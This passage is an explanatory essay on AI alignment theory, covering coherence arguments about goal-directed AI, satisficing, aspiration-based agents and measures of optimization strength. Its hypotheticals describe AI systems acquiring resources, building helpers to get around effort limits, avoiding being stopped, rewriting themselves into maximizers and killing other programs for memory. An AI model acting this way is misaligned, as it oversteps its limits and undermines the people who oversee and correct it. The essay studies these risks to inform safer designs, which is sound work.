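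Neither robot is steering the world towards anything. The twitching robot isn't trying to twitch as much as possible, a goal that might give it a reason to protect its power supply. If it breaks down tomorrow, the utility function that fits its behaviour assigns the highest utility to breaking down then. Shah adds that such a robot could in principle be intelligent, with an excellent model of the world that has no influence on its movements. He agrees that nobody would build that robot, but this is a fact about the people who build AI, not a consequence of the axioms.

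Bales gives an example that looks more like a money pump. A trader starts with an apple, pays a penny to swap it for a banana, pays another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and pays a third to get an apple back. The trader ends up with an apple again and is three pence poorer, but its preferences need not be cyclic. It may prefer a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2, and an apple to a carrot at time 3, and an apple at time 3 is a different outcome from an apple at time 1. Bales concludes that we learn nothing about what an AI will do from hearing that it will act as if it maximizes expected utility. We would also need to know something about its utility function and the probabilities it assigns.

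Shah also shows how little the axioms contribute by considering a world without chance, where an AI can predict the result of every action exactly. If the argument for catastrophe is sound, it should work there too. But most of the axioms are about lotteries, which don't exist in this world, so the only remaining requirement is that the AI rank outcomes consistently. It would be very strange if one could deduce a takeover from transitivity alone.

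The same freedom affects the fifth premise, that maximizing an imperfect proxy leads to an extreme people would reject. Suppose a utility function gives 1 to every acceptable history and, by mistake, to one in which someone needlessly stubs a toe, and gives 0 to the rest. Maximizing this slightly wrong function would not be a catastrophe. Shah thinks the usual worry applies to functions that are wrong about something general, such as whether people care that their experiences are real. Such functions already describe goals.

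Shah still expects people to build goal-directed systems, but he objects that people were presenting this prediction about engineering as if it were a theorem. He later wrote that he had become more inclined to think powerful AI would be goal-directed, because he now thought deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by rewarding it for results, was more likely to produce such AI.

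### Preferences about states of the world

The natural reply is that Shah lets utility depend on too much. If it can depend only on the state of the world, and not on how the world got there or what the agent did, then some behaviour fits no interesting utility function. Wentworth and Lorell prove a result of this kind in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*.

Imagine a robot in a house with three rooms. It can move from any room to any other in one step, and only the room it ends up in can have value. Its policy is to stay where it is. If it starts in the kitchen, it stays there even though it could go to the hall, so the policy is optimal only if the kitchen is at least as good as the hall. If it starts in the hall, it stays there too, so the hall must also be at least as good as the kitchen. The same reasoning applies to every pair of rooms, so the policy is optimal only if all three rooms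 are equally good, in which case every other policy is optimal too.

Wentworth and Lorell show that the policies with this defect are exactly those whose inconsistent choices link all the possible final states together. A similar result holds for policies that are only close to optimal. Their theorem doesn't require trades or adversaries, but the proof fails if the agent can be unsure which state it is in. The theorem also assumes that only final states have value, because any policy is again optimal if earlier steps can have arbitrary rewards. They take this to mean that coherence is a substantive requirement when an agent acts now for the sake of something far in the future.

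But no coherence theorem requires an AI's preferences to be only about states, as Richard Ngo (2019) points out in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms apply to an agent's preferences at a single moment, including preferences between options it will never face. The argument about AI is about behaviour that people observe over time, so it needs a new definition of coherence. Ngo considers two definitions, one that treats outcomes as states of the universe at an instant and another that treats them as complete courses of events.

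If preferences are over complete courses of events, Shah's problem returns. The traveller in Omohundro's example, who keeps paying to go round between San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley, may simply like round trips. If preferences are over snapshots of the world, the trip looks incoherent, but so do many sensible goals. Suppose you want to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. You couldn't tell from any snapshot whether you had succeeded, because the records might be missing or false. Ngo also gives Shah's example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Preferences over snapshots also can't express limits on the time and resources an AI may use.

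The snapshot could include more, such as a perfect tally of the book's readers. But if it records everything that has happened, each final state corresponds to one history, and any behaviour again fits some utility function.

Ngo's other objection to snapshots is that nobody returns to exactly the same one. The traveller who gets back to San Francisco is older and has new memories. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we would call them inconsistent because we ignore their memory of refusing, but the axioms don't tell an agent to ignore it. To call an AI's behaviour incoherent, we have to group outcomes by the features that people find important, and Ngo thinks the standard arguments no longer apply once we do. He would stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and talk instead about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgement.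 He later wrote that he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, but that he stood by the broad thrust of the argument.

Wentworth thinks this gives up too early. In a discussion with Shah, he argued that the trivial explanations work less well when we know what a system would have done in other circumstances, which we can often find out for software. We could make three copies of Bales's trader at time 1 and offer each a different pair of fruits. If one copy picked the banana over the apple, another the carrot over the banana, and the third the apple over the carrot, we could not explain the choices by when they were made. Shah agreed that expected-utility maximization is not an empty idea when we have such evidence. But his own utility function would still fit these choices, because it covers what a system would do after every possible history, including every possible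 offer. The experiment is informative only if we also assume that the trader cares about fruit and not about which pair it was offered.

For a particular system, assumptions like this are often easy to make. Wentworth's example is a bacterium searching for food. Its energy is limited, so we can ask whether it wastes any and use a theorem about efficient choices to make testable predictions about it. Shah accepts this and objects only to arguments that assume nothing about an AI except that it is intelligent, because from that alone nobody can know which resources it cares about or test what it would do.

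Other assumptions about the utility function lead to stronger conclusions. Alex Turner studied agents whose rewards are drawn at random and attached to states. He proved that when such an agent gives enough weight to the distant future, its best policy tends to lead to parts of the world from which it can still reach many different final states. Some rewards make twitching optimal, but they are rare in this model. The result applies to real AI only if the objectives that training produces resemble random ones in this respect.

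Bales suggests two ways to learn what an AI's utility function might look like. Researchers could study current training methods, on the assumption that future AI will come from similar ones, or argue that capable systems tend to have simple utility functions. One simple function gives a point for every chess game the system wins. Because it doesn't limit how many games count, or when and where they are played, it gives the system a reason to survive and acquire resources. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says that a theory that could predict a system's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance, which implies that nobody has one yet. Bales also points out that if we knew this much about an AI's goals, that knowledge might be more useful than knowing that it maximizes expected utility.

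### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

Ronny Fernandez proposed a different connection between maximization and goals in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He accepts that every system maximizes some utility function, but he thinks we should ask when treating a system as a maximizer helps us predict what it will do. You could predict a chess program's next move by working through its source code by hand, but it is much easier to ask what you would do in its position if you wanted to win. For the twitching robot, a short program that prints "twitch" over and over makes perfect predictions. A program that modelled the whole world and searched for the action with the best consequences, according to a function that rewards whatever the robot actually does, would be far longer and no more accurate.

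Fernandez offers two versions of his definition. A system seems goal-directed to you if treating it as a maximizer is your best way to predict it. It is goal-directed in a more objective sense if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as a maximizer. The choice of programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount.

Shah replied that many people's best model of a laptop is that it has goals of its own, but they shouldn't worry that their laptops will take over the world. This is a good objection to the version that depends on what the observer knows. It is weaker against the other version, because a short program that predicts a laptop would presumably describe the laptop's software, not goals. Another commenter made the more practical objection that to find out whether a proposed AI is best modelled as a maximizer, we would have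 to work out how it behaves and compare that with how various maximizers behave. By then we could probably answer the question we care about directly, such as whether the AI would deceive us.

Fernandez also expects that most systems more intelligent than people will be best modelled as maximizers or something close to them. This is the step in dispute, and he left the argument for it to another post. One commenter on Shah's essay tried to argue for it from physical limits. A system with an arbitrary response to every possible history would need a table of responses too large to fit in the universe, so real systems must be more regular. This is true, but a system can be simple enough to build and still have no goals, as with a random number generator connected to a robot's motors.

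### Coherence as a pressure

Coherence might make goals more likely even if it doesn't entail them. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) objects that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, whereas people who worry about AI want to know what is probable. She also argues that coherence depends on a system's actual preferences and beliefs, not merely on whether an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour.

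She compares two cars parked in driveways, each with a couple inside. One couple is happily talking. The other couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. From outside, both cars are doing the same thing. But the second couple has a reason to resolve the conflict and drive off, so we should expect the cars to behave differently later.

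An AI could be in the second couple's position. Grace imagines an assistant that buys you a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It then upgrades to a 7-dollar membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a 1-dollar discount for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay 6 dollars a week instead of 5, and you can't attend the morning classes. The assistant may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it wants you to have a good membership and to keep your money, and merely weighs these aims differently in each decision, then it is wasting your money by its own standards and has a reason to make its preferences more consistent.

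The agent might make the change itself, its makers might make it, or competition might favour agents that waste less. *Agency and Coherence* illustrates selection with a population of replicators that start with random reflexes, each of which turns one local situation into another. Some replicators have reflexes that turn a first situation into a second, the second into a third, and so on back to the first. Such a replicator expends effort without achieving anything, which puts it at a disadvantage if effort uses up resources.

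Grace then argues that these changes would usually make a system more goal-directed. Suppose an AI is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. If it becomes coherent, it will more likely settle on a price of about twelve than develop a strong preference for one particular sequence of purchases. It will pursue much the same goals as before, with less waste. An incoherent system is like two people who keep taking turns to drive a car towards different places, and so get less far in any direction than either would alone. Shah's twitching robot may count as coherent, but any process that removes inconsistencies is unlikely to produce it.

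Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. She notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent, although software may be easier to change than people. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), she later listed conditions for the pressure to change an agent from within. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hidden in the relations between many preferences. The likely losses must be large enough for the agent to prioritize the problem. It must also be able to change its preferences, and the prospect of loss must motivate it to do so.

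The last condition is not trivially met. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and 1 dollar, and also between an apple and 2 dollars. It would then be willing to swap 2 dollars for an apple and the apple for 1 dollar. We would say it has lost a dollar, but each trade was fair by the agent's own valuations, so it could equally well conclude that 1 dollar and 2 dollars are worth the same. Grace thinks incoherent agents often want to reform in practice, as people do, but she leaves open whether their own values require it.

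Shah largely agreed with her. In the comments on Grace's post, they agreed to distinguish between having goals weakly and having them strongly. A system has goals weakly if outcomes sometimes affect what it does, and strongly if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Both accept that coherence could push a system from weak goals towards strong ones. Neither thinks it could give goals to a system that has none, and Shah regards the step from intelligence to weak goals as the less well supported. In 2021 he gave a superintelligent expert system and GPT-3, a language model of the time, as examples of systems that might not care about anything.

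Ngo's answer was more sceptical. His only objection to the claim that a system with weak goals has reason to become a maximizer is that he doesn't know what it means for a real system to be one. Grace wants to look at preferences inside the system, but she defines them as a tendency to favour some outcomes over others, which is a fact about behaviour. Ngo compares utility to the health points of a video game character. One could prove theorems about health points, and they clearly have something to do with health. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, replied that a theorem showing doctors how to assign health points to patients would greatly help them decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said it would be a bad idea to design an artificial liver by trying to give it as many health points as possible, because the concept isn't defined at the level of cells and tissues. He thinks people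 make the same mistake when they reason about AI design in terms of the AI's utilities.

Training is a more direct route to goals. Another critic of Shah argued that when people train an AI in an environment that grades later outcomes, training will weed out strategies that run in circles. An AI could in theory have an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades, but it would score badly and training would remove that preference. This plausibly explains how a system could come to care about outcomes, but as a reply to the critic observed, it adds the premise that Shah had said was missing. Coherence helps show only what follows if an agent cares about outcomes, not why it would care about them.

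### The price of avoiding every exploitable pattern

Grace's argument makes it likely that some pressure towards coherence exists. Bales notes that developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent and that commercial selection will favour the systems that perform best. If exploitable preferences make a system less competent, both should reduce them, but Bales doubts that all of them would disappear.

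Bales points out that some organizations are exploitable despite fierce competition. Suppose a company's board consists of Alice, Bob and Carol. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. All three directors can have consistent preferences, yet by majority vote the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies keep voting this way, presumably because the cycles rarely hurt them or because voting has other advantages. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. A more intelligent agent notices more distinctions and forms more detailed preferences, which gives it more chances to be inconsistent. He doesn't consider any of this decisive.

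His main argument is that making an AI's preferences consistent may not be worth the effort. An inconsistency does no harm unless somebody knows about it, wants to exploit it, and is able to. If an AI has cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, only a trader who has some of the mineral can profit from them. Besides, most real exploitation works by other means. Swindlers give their victims false information, employers use economic power, and investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with. An AI that satisfied every axiom would still be vulnerable to all of these methods. Its makers might therefore do better to improve its understanding of finance than to perfect the structure of its preferences.

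Against this sort of point, Wentworth and Lorell argue that the world constantly presents agents with choices, so an agent can waste resources without any adversary. Bales accepts that ordinary events could lead an inconsistent agent into a loss. But he thinks this justifies immunity to such losses only in situations the agent is likely to meet, whereas the argument for full coherence requires immunity in all situations. Competition may not weed out inconsistent agents either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites economic research on how competitive markets protect people whose preferences violate expected utility theory, and on how such preferences can be evolutionarily stable.

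An AI that designs its own successor may have a reason to keep a cycle in its preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and could build a successor that prefers A to C. The successor would sometimes spend resources to get A rather than C, and the present AI, which prefers C, would regard this as spending resources on something worse. The AI's own preferences may therefore work against the internal pressure toward coherence that Grace describes.

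Perfect coherence also takes too much computation. An agent that chooses among 10 actions at each of 20 steps has 10^20 possible plans, and each further step multiplies that number by 10. In the classical picture, agents update their beliefs perfectly and find the best of an exponentially large number of possible futures. *Math for AI safety* calls this picture's assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback. Even if an agent only acted as if it were maximizing, without doing the calculation, something in its design would have to have solved the problem for it to always make the right choice.

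Some utility functions are harder to maximize than others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who values a road network more highly if a traveller can visit every town within a certain cost. Checking whether even one large network meets this standard can take impractically long. They also cite Camara (2022), who showed that an agent can compute consistent choices in a reasonable time for some simple classes of utility function, but not for a large class of others. An agent with one of the harder functions can maximize it approximately and violate the axioms, or it can be coherent by obeying the axioms but give up on coming even close to the maximum of its original function.

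Bales doesn't think intractability settles the matter. An agent can make the calculation manageable by describing the world in less detail, though it then misses some of the world's complexity, or by using methods that only approximate the best choice. He concludes that advanced AI will probably be pushed towards approximating an agent that nobody can exploit, though it may not get very close. He expects this pressure to be strongest in situations that arise often and where exploitation is a serious risk. This is a weaker claim than the one he set out to examine.

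Critics of the maximizer premise should not expect too much from this conclusion. A chess program can't calculate the best move in most positions either, and it still beats every human player. If an AI has a dangerous goal, approximate maximization could be enough to do harm. Bales's argument does undermine the inference that a competent AI would be coherent in every situation, including situations that no one has tested or trained for. Another reason to doubt that inference, given by a commenter on a related discussion, is that coherence requires an agent to know and modify itself, whereas capability mostly consists of knowledge about the world, so an AI could gain a lot of capability without much coherence.

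### Coherence within one context

If a system can be consistent in some situations and not in others, designers might be able to choose where it is consistent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call such systems locally coherent and argue that people already use them as tools. A route planner or a theorem prover may choose very effectively within its task, but it has no preferences about anything else, often because it does not represent anything else.

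Chess programs seem to fit this description. One of Shah's commenters observed that they had become superhuman without anyone seeing them shut down other programs on the same computer to get more memory. Another described how a chess program could learn to do this. Early in a game, it might examine so many positions that it uses up the computer's memory. The operating system may then kill other programs, leaving more memory for the rest of the game. If that helps the chess program win, training could reinforce the behavior, even though it would have no representation of the other programs. The case is hypothetical, and a simple memory limit would prevent it, but it shows that a system with no goals outside its task could still have effects outside it.

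Local coherence is harder to arrange in a general assistant that understands its users and keeps working from one task to the next. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show that one obvious design, scoring the assistant on its current task and adding up the scores over time, fails. If the assistant earns 10 points for an easy request and only 4 for a hard one, it has a reason to persuade you to ask for easy things. Its aims change with every request, but its preferences still fit a single utility function, the total score, which depends on what you ask for next.

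Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest adapting Thornley's shutdown proposal, so that the assistant prefers one course of events to another only when both contain the same requests at the same times. The assistant would then try to do each task well but would not reliably tend to steer you from one request to another. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to build such preferences into large systems, but think doing so may be unnecessary if people can agree to keep powerful AI limited to bounded tasks.

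## Satisficing: goals and effort that stop at enough

A system can be coherent and have goals without looking for the best way to achieve them. People often stop at the first option that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. A capable AI system that did the same would be a counterexample to premise 4, the claim that such systems search hard for the highest-scoring option.

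### Simon's house seller

Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), describes a house seller who would be satisfied with 15,000 dollars. Offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller must answer each before seeing the next. A seller who knew how likely every future offer was could calculate the acceptance price with the highest expected proceeds, but this requires almost complete information about the market. Simon's seller instead starts with a high acceptance price, adjusts it up or down as offers come in, and takes the first offer that meets it.

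Simon wanted to explain how people cope with limited knowledge and computing power. He wasn't proposing a safety measure, and satisficing in his sense can make a decision-maker more effective. He estimated that 16 moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal variations. By looking for a clearly winning position instead of the best move, he could cut the variations to examine to fewer than 100.

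In his Nobel lecture (1978), Simon adds that people's standards rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. A very capable AI system would find good options easily, so its standard would keep rising. Simon thinks that in the long run this might lead to the same choices as optimization that accounts for the effort of searching. A designer who wants an AI system to stop at enough would therefore have to keep its standard fixed.

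### A ceiling, a threshold and a limit on effort

Writers on AI have used "satisficing" for at least three designs. The system might have a utility function with a ceiling, so that, for example, no outcome counts as better than a full cauldron. It might accept any plan whose expected utility is above a threshold. Or it might limit how much effort it puts in. These designs behave differently when the task is to put four buckets of water in the cauldron.

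With a ceiling, the utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise, so 4,000 buckets are worth no more than four. But the machine can't be certain that four buckets will be enough, because the cauldron might leak or somebody might take water out. If pouring four buckets and switching off gives a 0.999 chance of success, and building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron gives 0.9999, a machine that maximizes expected utility builds the helpers. Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Mild optimization* makes the general argument that if every plan can be improved slightly by using a little more energy, the machine will use all the energy it can reach.

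The ceiling does make the machine less willing to gamble. Suppose that building helpers carries a 1% risk that people will notice, stop the machine and empty the cauldron. Its chance of success is about 99%, so it does better to pour four buckets and switch off. Without the ceiling, the machine would take the risk, because a 99% chance of 4,000 buckets would be worth 3,960, compared with about four for the modest plan. This protection weakens as capability grows, because a more capable machine may be able to build helpers with less risk of being stopped, and it builds them once that risk falls below about 0.09%.

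A threshold removes the need to chase the last fraction of a percent. If the machine accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of a full cauldron, pouring four buckets is good enough. But so is the flood. The threshold permits both plans, and which one the machine chooses depends on the order in which it considers them or on how it breaks ties. If it tries plans with short instructions first, it may come across "keep pouring" before "pour four buckets, check the level and switch off". As *Mild optimization* points out, it is as easy to build in a step that takes the highest-ranked candidate as one that takes any good candidate. In a 2021 post called *Satisficers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner extended to satisficers the tendency he had found in maximizers. (A quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of options as drawn from a trusted distribution, is one attempt to settle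 which acceptable plan the machine chooses.)

The threshold also has to apply to the right quantity. If the machine accepts any plan that delivers an expected four buckets, it can accept a plan with a one-in-a-thousand chance of 4,000 buckets and no water otherwise. A threshold on the chance of a full cauldron rules out this gamble but still permits the flood.

Limiting effort is closer to what people mean when they ask someone not to overdo a task, but it is hard to decide whose effort counts. The machine in the earlier story obeyed a 50-kilogram limit by building other machines, and it could get around a limit on its own computing the same way. *Mild optimization* compares this to a very intelligent person who gets lazy and builds an AI to do the work, because building it takes only bounded effort. The limit therefore has to cover whatever the system builds or delegates to. Even then, some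 cases are borderline, such as installing a thermostat. A thermostat keeps pushing a room towards one temperature, so the system has added some optimization to the world, although nobody would call the thermostat a second agent.

### Putting a price on effort

A designer could also set no limit on the machine's effort but subtract a penalty from its score for each step. Suppose it can check the cauldron and top it up. After one check, the chance of failure is 0.1, and each further check cuts that chance tenfold. A full cauldron adds 1 to the score, and each check subtracts 0.001.

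| Checks | Chance of success | Total cost | Success minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.899 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.988 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.003 | 0.996 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.004 | 0.9959 |

The third check raises the chance of success by 0.009, which is enough to justify the effort. A fourth would raise it by only 0.0009, too little to justify another check, so the machine stops after three.

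This machine is still a maximizer, because it picks the number of checks with the highest score. It stops because the score includes the cost of checking. In his Nobel Prize lecture, Simon says that the economist George Stigler modelled search in this way, with the searcher balancing the cost of looking further against the expected gain. Simon had shown in 1956 how to model the sale of a house in much the same way. But he didn't think the model explained much about people, who usually can't estimate these costs and gains. The designer of an AI system would have to supply the costs.

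A more capable machine will probably need less effort for each check. How many more checks it then makes depends on how quickly the benefit of each further check declines. If the effort per check in the example falls ten-thousandfold, the machine makes seven checks instead of three. If the chance of failure fell more slowly, to 1/n after n checks, the machine would make 32 checks at the original effort per check and 3,162 at the lower one.

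The penalty on effort also has to capture what people care about. Suppose it counts only the machine's own actions, and building a helper adds a penalty of 0.0005. The machine will build the helper and leave all the checking to it, because this brings the chance of success close to 1 for a smaller penalty than a single check. If the penalty counts only electricity, the machine may burn the furniture for power. The penalty is a proxy, and the machine has a reason to look for methods whose downsides it doesn't count.

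### Whether a satisficer would stay one

A satisficer that can rewrite its own code might not remain a satisficer. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) considers a system that aims for a certain level of expected utility. A maximizer with the same utility function would always choose the option with the highest expected utility, which the satisficer does not always do. Replacing itself with a maximizer should therefore never lower the satisficer's expected utility, unless others punish it for being a maximizer. If reaching the target takes a complicated plan and rewriting the code is simple, the easiest course is to become a maximizer, which can then work out the plan. Armstrong concludes that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless very good rules stop them from becoming maximizers.

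A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself. Sally wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips from a game show. The prize depends on a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns that down she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for 10, and her expected prize would be ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. So she turns herself into a maximizer before the show begins.

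Another commenter replied that Sally could choose a whole strategy in advance, such as "refuse the 9", and stick to it without rewriting anything. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer. In the example it would, but only because 9 is the highest expected prize the game allows. If her target were 8.5, Sally could accept the first offer and would have no reason to change. A third commenter pointed out that when several strategies meet the target, a satisficer that plans ahead can still choose among them by some other rule.

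The title of Armstrong's post is therefore stronger than his argument. A satisficer whose current way of deciding already meets its target doesn't need to become a maximizer. But it has no reason to avoid becoming one, and may do so if that is the first acceptable plan it finds. Armstrong's exception could also matter in practice. One commenter suggested that a satisficer might make modest demands because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition and might fail.

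Yudkowsky calls a way of deciding reflectively consistent if a system that uses it can approve of building another system that decides in the same way, and reflectively stable if the system would approve only of such successors. Satisficing is consistent but not stable. If a satisficer's threshold is a 0.95 chance of a full cauldron, it can accept a satisficing successor with a 0.96 chance or a maximizing successor with a 0.9999 chance. A maximizer will ordinarily reject a satisficing successor because it expects a worse result.

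A satisficer's change into a maximizer is hard to reverse, so even a small risk at each redesign accumulates. Suppose a satisficer redesigns itself 100 times, with a 1% chance each time that the acceptable design it picks is a maximizer. The chance that it remains a satisficer throughout is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The 1% is invented, and a system that never redesigns itself or builds successors doesn't run this risk. But a designer who relies on satisficing has to prevent the change, since the satisficer has no reason to.

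A fix that required the system to keep its expected utility above the threshold forever would backfire, as a reply in the discussion of Armstrong's post explains. Once the system reached the threshold, it could blind itself or switch itself off. It would then receive no new information, so its expected utility could never fall.

### Set points and diminishing returns

Another option is to change the goal so that too much is as bad as too little. One of Armstrong's critics proposed a utility of 1 when the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. A system with this goal would have no reason to become a paperclip maximizer, because a maximizer would make too many. Armstrong answered that such a system is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function. They agreed that their remaining disagreement was about terminology.

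Living things similarly keep quantities such as body temperature near a set point. Roland Pihlakas, who has written about applying this idea to AI, proposed in 2025 training systems with concave utility functions, which build in diminishing returns. For the cauldron, the machine could lose (w − 4)² points when there are w buckets of water. It would lose nothing at four buckets, 1 point at five, and almost 16 million at 4,000, so causing the flood would be among its lowest-scoring actions.

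With several set points, squaring the distances also favours balance. A machine that is 2 units away from one set point and exactly at another loses 4 points, while a machine that is 1 unit away from each loses only 2. But as with the wheat and the forest, this protects only what the objective includes, so a machine with set points for the water and the electricity bill may still wreck the furniture.

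One commenter on Armstrong's post was more hopeful about objectives with many parts. A system whose goal is to get enough of several things can't just maximize one of them, because it might then have too little of another. Armstrong replied that many thresholds are formally equivalent to one. If the goal is for the expected values of U1 and U2 to exceed N1 and N2, the system can take the smaller of U1 − N1 and U2 − N2 as its utility and require that utility's expected value to be above 0. The commenter answered that the combined goal is still much harder to satisfy in a harmful way, because things people care about tend to depend on one another, so the more of them an objective covers, the harder it is to meet every target while ruining something it leaves out. This is plausible for things like health and clean water, but nobody in the discussion offered evidence of how far it extends.

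A set point doesn't stop the machine from trying too hard, either. If it is unsure of the water level, with a standard deviation of 0.1 buckets around the target of 4, its expected loss is 0.1² = 0.01. Better measurements that reduce the standard deviation to 0.01 cut the loss to 0.0001. The machine would gain a little from even better instruments, and from guarding the cauldron against anyone who might disturb it. (Whether trained language models respect set points at all is a separate question, which researchers have begun to test.)

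### Aspiration-based designs

Jobst Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and several colleagues have developed agents that have no quantity to maximize. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes giving such an agent a range of acceptable results, called an aspiration, such as buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent's task is to bring the expected totals into this range.

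The algorithm is easiest to follow when there is one quantity and the aspiration is a single number. The agent first uses its world model to calculate the lowest and highest expected totals it can reach from each state and after each action. It then repeats four steps until the task ends.

1. It gives each possible action a target. This is the current target if the agent could still reach it after taking that action, and otherwise the nearest total it could reach.
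2. It picks one action freely. If the target for that action is too high or too low, it also picks an action that can compensate.
3. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make their average target equal to the current one.
4. It acts, observes the result and sets a new target for the rest of the task. This lies at the same relative position between the lowest and highest reachable totals as the action's target did.

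Suppose a robot has two rounds in which to bring an expected four buckets of water to a cauldron. In each round it can wait, carry two buckets, or turn on a hose that delivers ten. If it carries two buckets in the first round, its new target is two, so it can carry two more and finish with exactly four. If it waits, its target is still four, and no single action delivers exactly that amount. It might then carry two buckets with probability ¾ and use the hose with probability ¼. This gives ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 10 = 4, but the cauldron overflows one time in four.

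Dima and colleagues proved that their algorithm fulfils any feasible aspiration. The proof assumes that the agent has a correct model of a world with finitely many states and can never return to a state it has left. The guarantee is about averages, so the robot that sometimes floods the room can still meet it.

Dima and colleagues are optimistic mainly because an agent can usually fulfil an aspiration in many ways but can maximize in only a few. The agent can use this freedom to be careful. For example, it might prefer plans whose results vary little, in which case the robot would carry two buckets in each round. It might also stay close to a default policy learned from people, or avoid states from which a malfunction could make the future very unpredictable. They advise against pushing any of these criteria to its limit, since each could have flaws. Instead, they would have the agent choose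 at random, favouring actions that look safer.

An aspiration can also specify probabilities. The robot's owner could ask for at least a 0.95 chance of a full cauldron and at most a 0.01 chance of an overflow, which would rule out the plan with the hose. This gives the owner a guarantee against overflowing that a simple threshold on success does not. But the owner has to think of overflowing first. Any harm left out of the aspiration is left to the general safety criteria, which come with no such guarantee.

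The method needs a reasonable amount of computing. With several quantities, the agent uses a few reference plans whose expected results surround the target. Once it has found them, the preparation takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions between states. Dima and colleagues have not proved how long finding the plans takes, but in simulations of small random environments, the number of attempts grew roughly in line with the number of quantities. Their preliminary experiments with a single quantity suggest that an agent could learn what it needs by reinforcement learning instead of starting with a complete model. These settings are much simpler than those a general assistant would face in an office or on the internet.

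An agent that starts with only a minimum to reach is a satisficer at first, but this algorithm may later give it targets below the maximum, so that it avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would. But the proof doesn't establish reflective stability. If the agent's model includes the option of building a maximizer and telling it to deliver four buckets, the agent could also reach its target that way. The safety criteria might count against this option if the model represents what the maximizer could do afterward.

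## Optimization strength: how hard a proxy can be pushed before it fails

A satisficer limits how good a result it tries to get. A designer could also limit how selective a system is. Picking the better of two plans and picking the best of a billion are both optimization, but a proxy that works well for the first may fail for the second. The truth of premise 5, that maximizing an imperfect proxy leads to something people would reject, therefore depends on how strong the optimization is and what kind of errors the proxy contains.

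### Measuring optimization

*Optimization*, a wiki entry that Yudkowsky last edited in 2026, describes how to measure optimization in bits. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability of getting a result at least as good without any optimization. If only one random try in 1,024 would do as well, the result shows 10 bits of optimization, because 1,024 is 2^10. A one-in-a-million result shows 19.9 bits. Each extra bit halves the share of random tries that would do as well.

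The measured amount of optimization depends on what counts as a random try. Any readable sentence shows an enormous amount compared with random keystrokes, but almost none compared with a language model's usual output.

Best-of-n selection is a simple way to optimize a language model's answers. The model writes n answers to a question, a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer) scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Choosing one answer from 1,024 applies roughly 10 bits of selection.

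A second measure, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, compares a system's whole pattern of behaviour with its starting point. If Q is the original probability of each option and P is the new one, the divergence is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all options. It is zero if nothing has changed. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits, but researchers mostly use natural logarithms, which give it in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A system that picks at random from the top 1/1,024 of options makes each of them 1,024 times as likely as before, so its divergence is exactly 10 bits. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, or about 8.6 bits when n is 1,024, which is a little lower because the best of 1,024 answers falls outside the top 1/1,024 about 37% of the time.

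A change can be dangerous even when the divergence is small. Suppose a chatbot behaves as before, except that it now gives away a password in one conversation in 1,000 instead of one in a billion. The divergence is only about 0.013 nats. A chatbot that began answering every question in French would diverge far more and do much less harm.

### Light and heavy tails

Suppose an option's proxy score is its true value plus an independent error. A system that selects for high scores then selects for both high true value and large positive error. If the two are normally distributed with the same variance, true value makes up on average half of any above-average score, so it keeps rising at half the proxy's rate, however strong the selection. If the error had nine times the variance of the true value, true value would still rise, but at a tenth of the proxy's rate.

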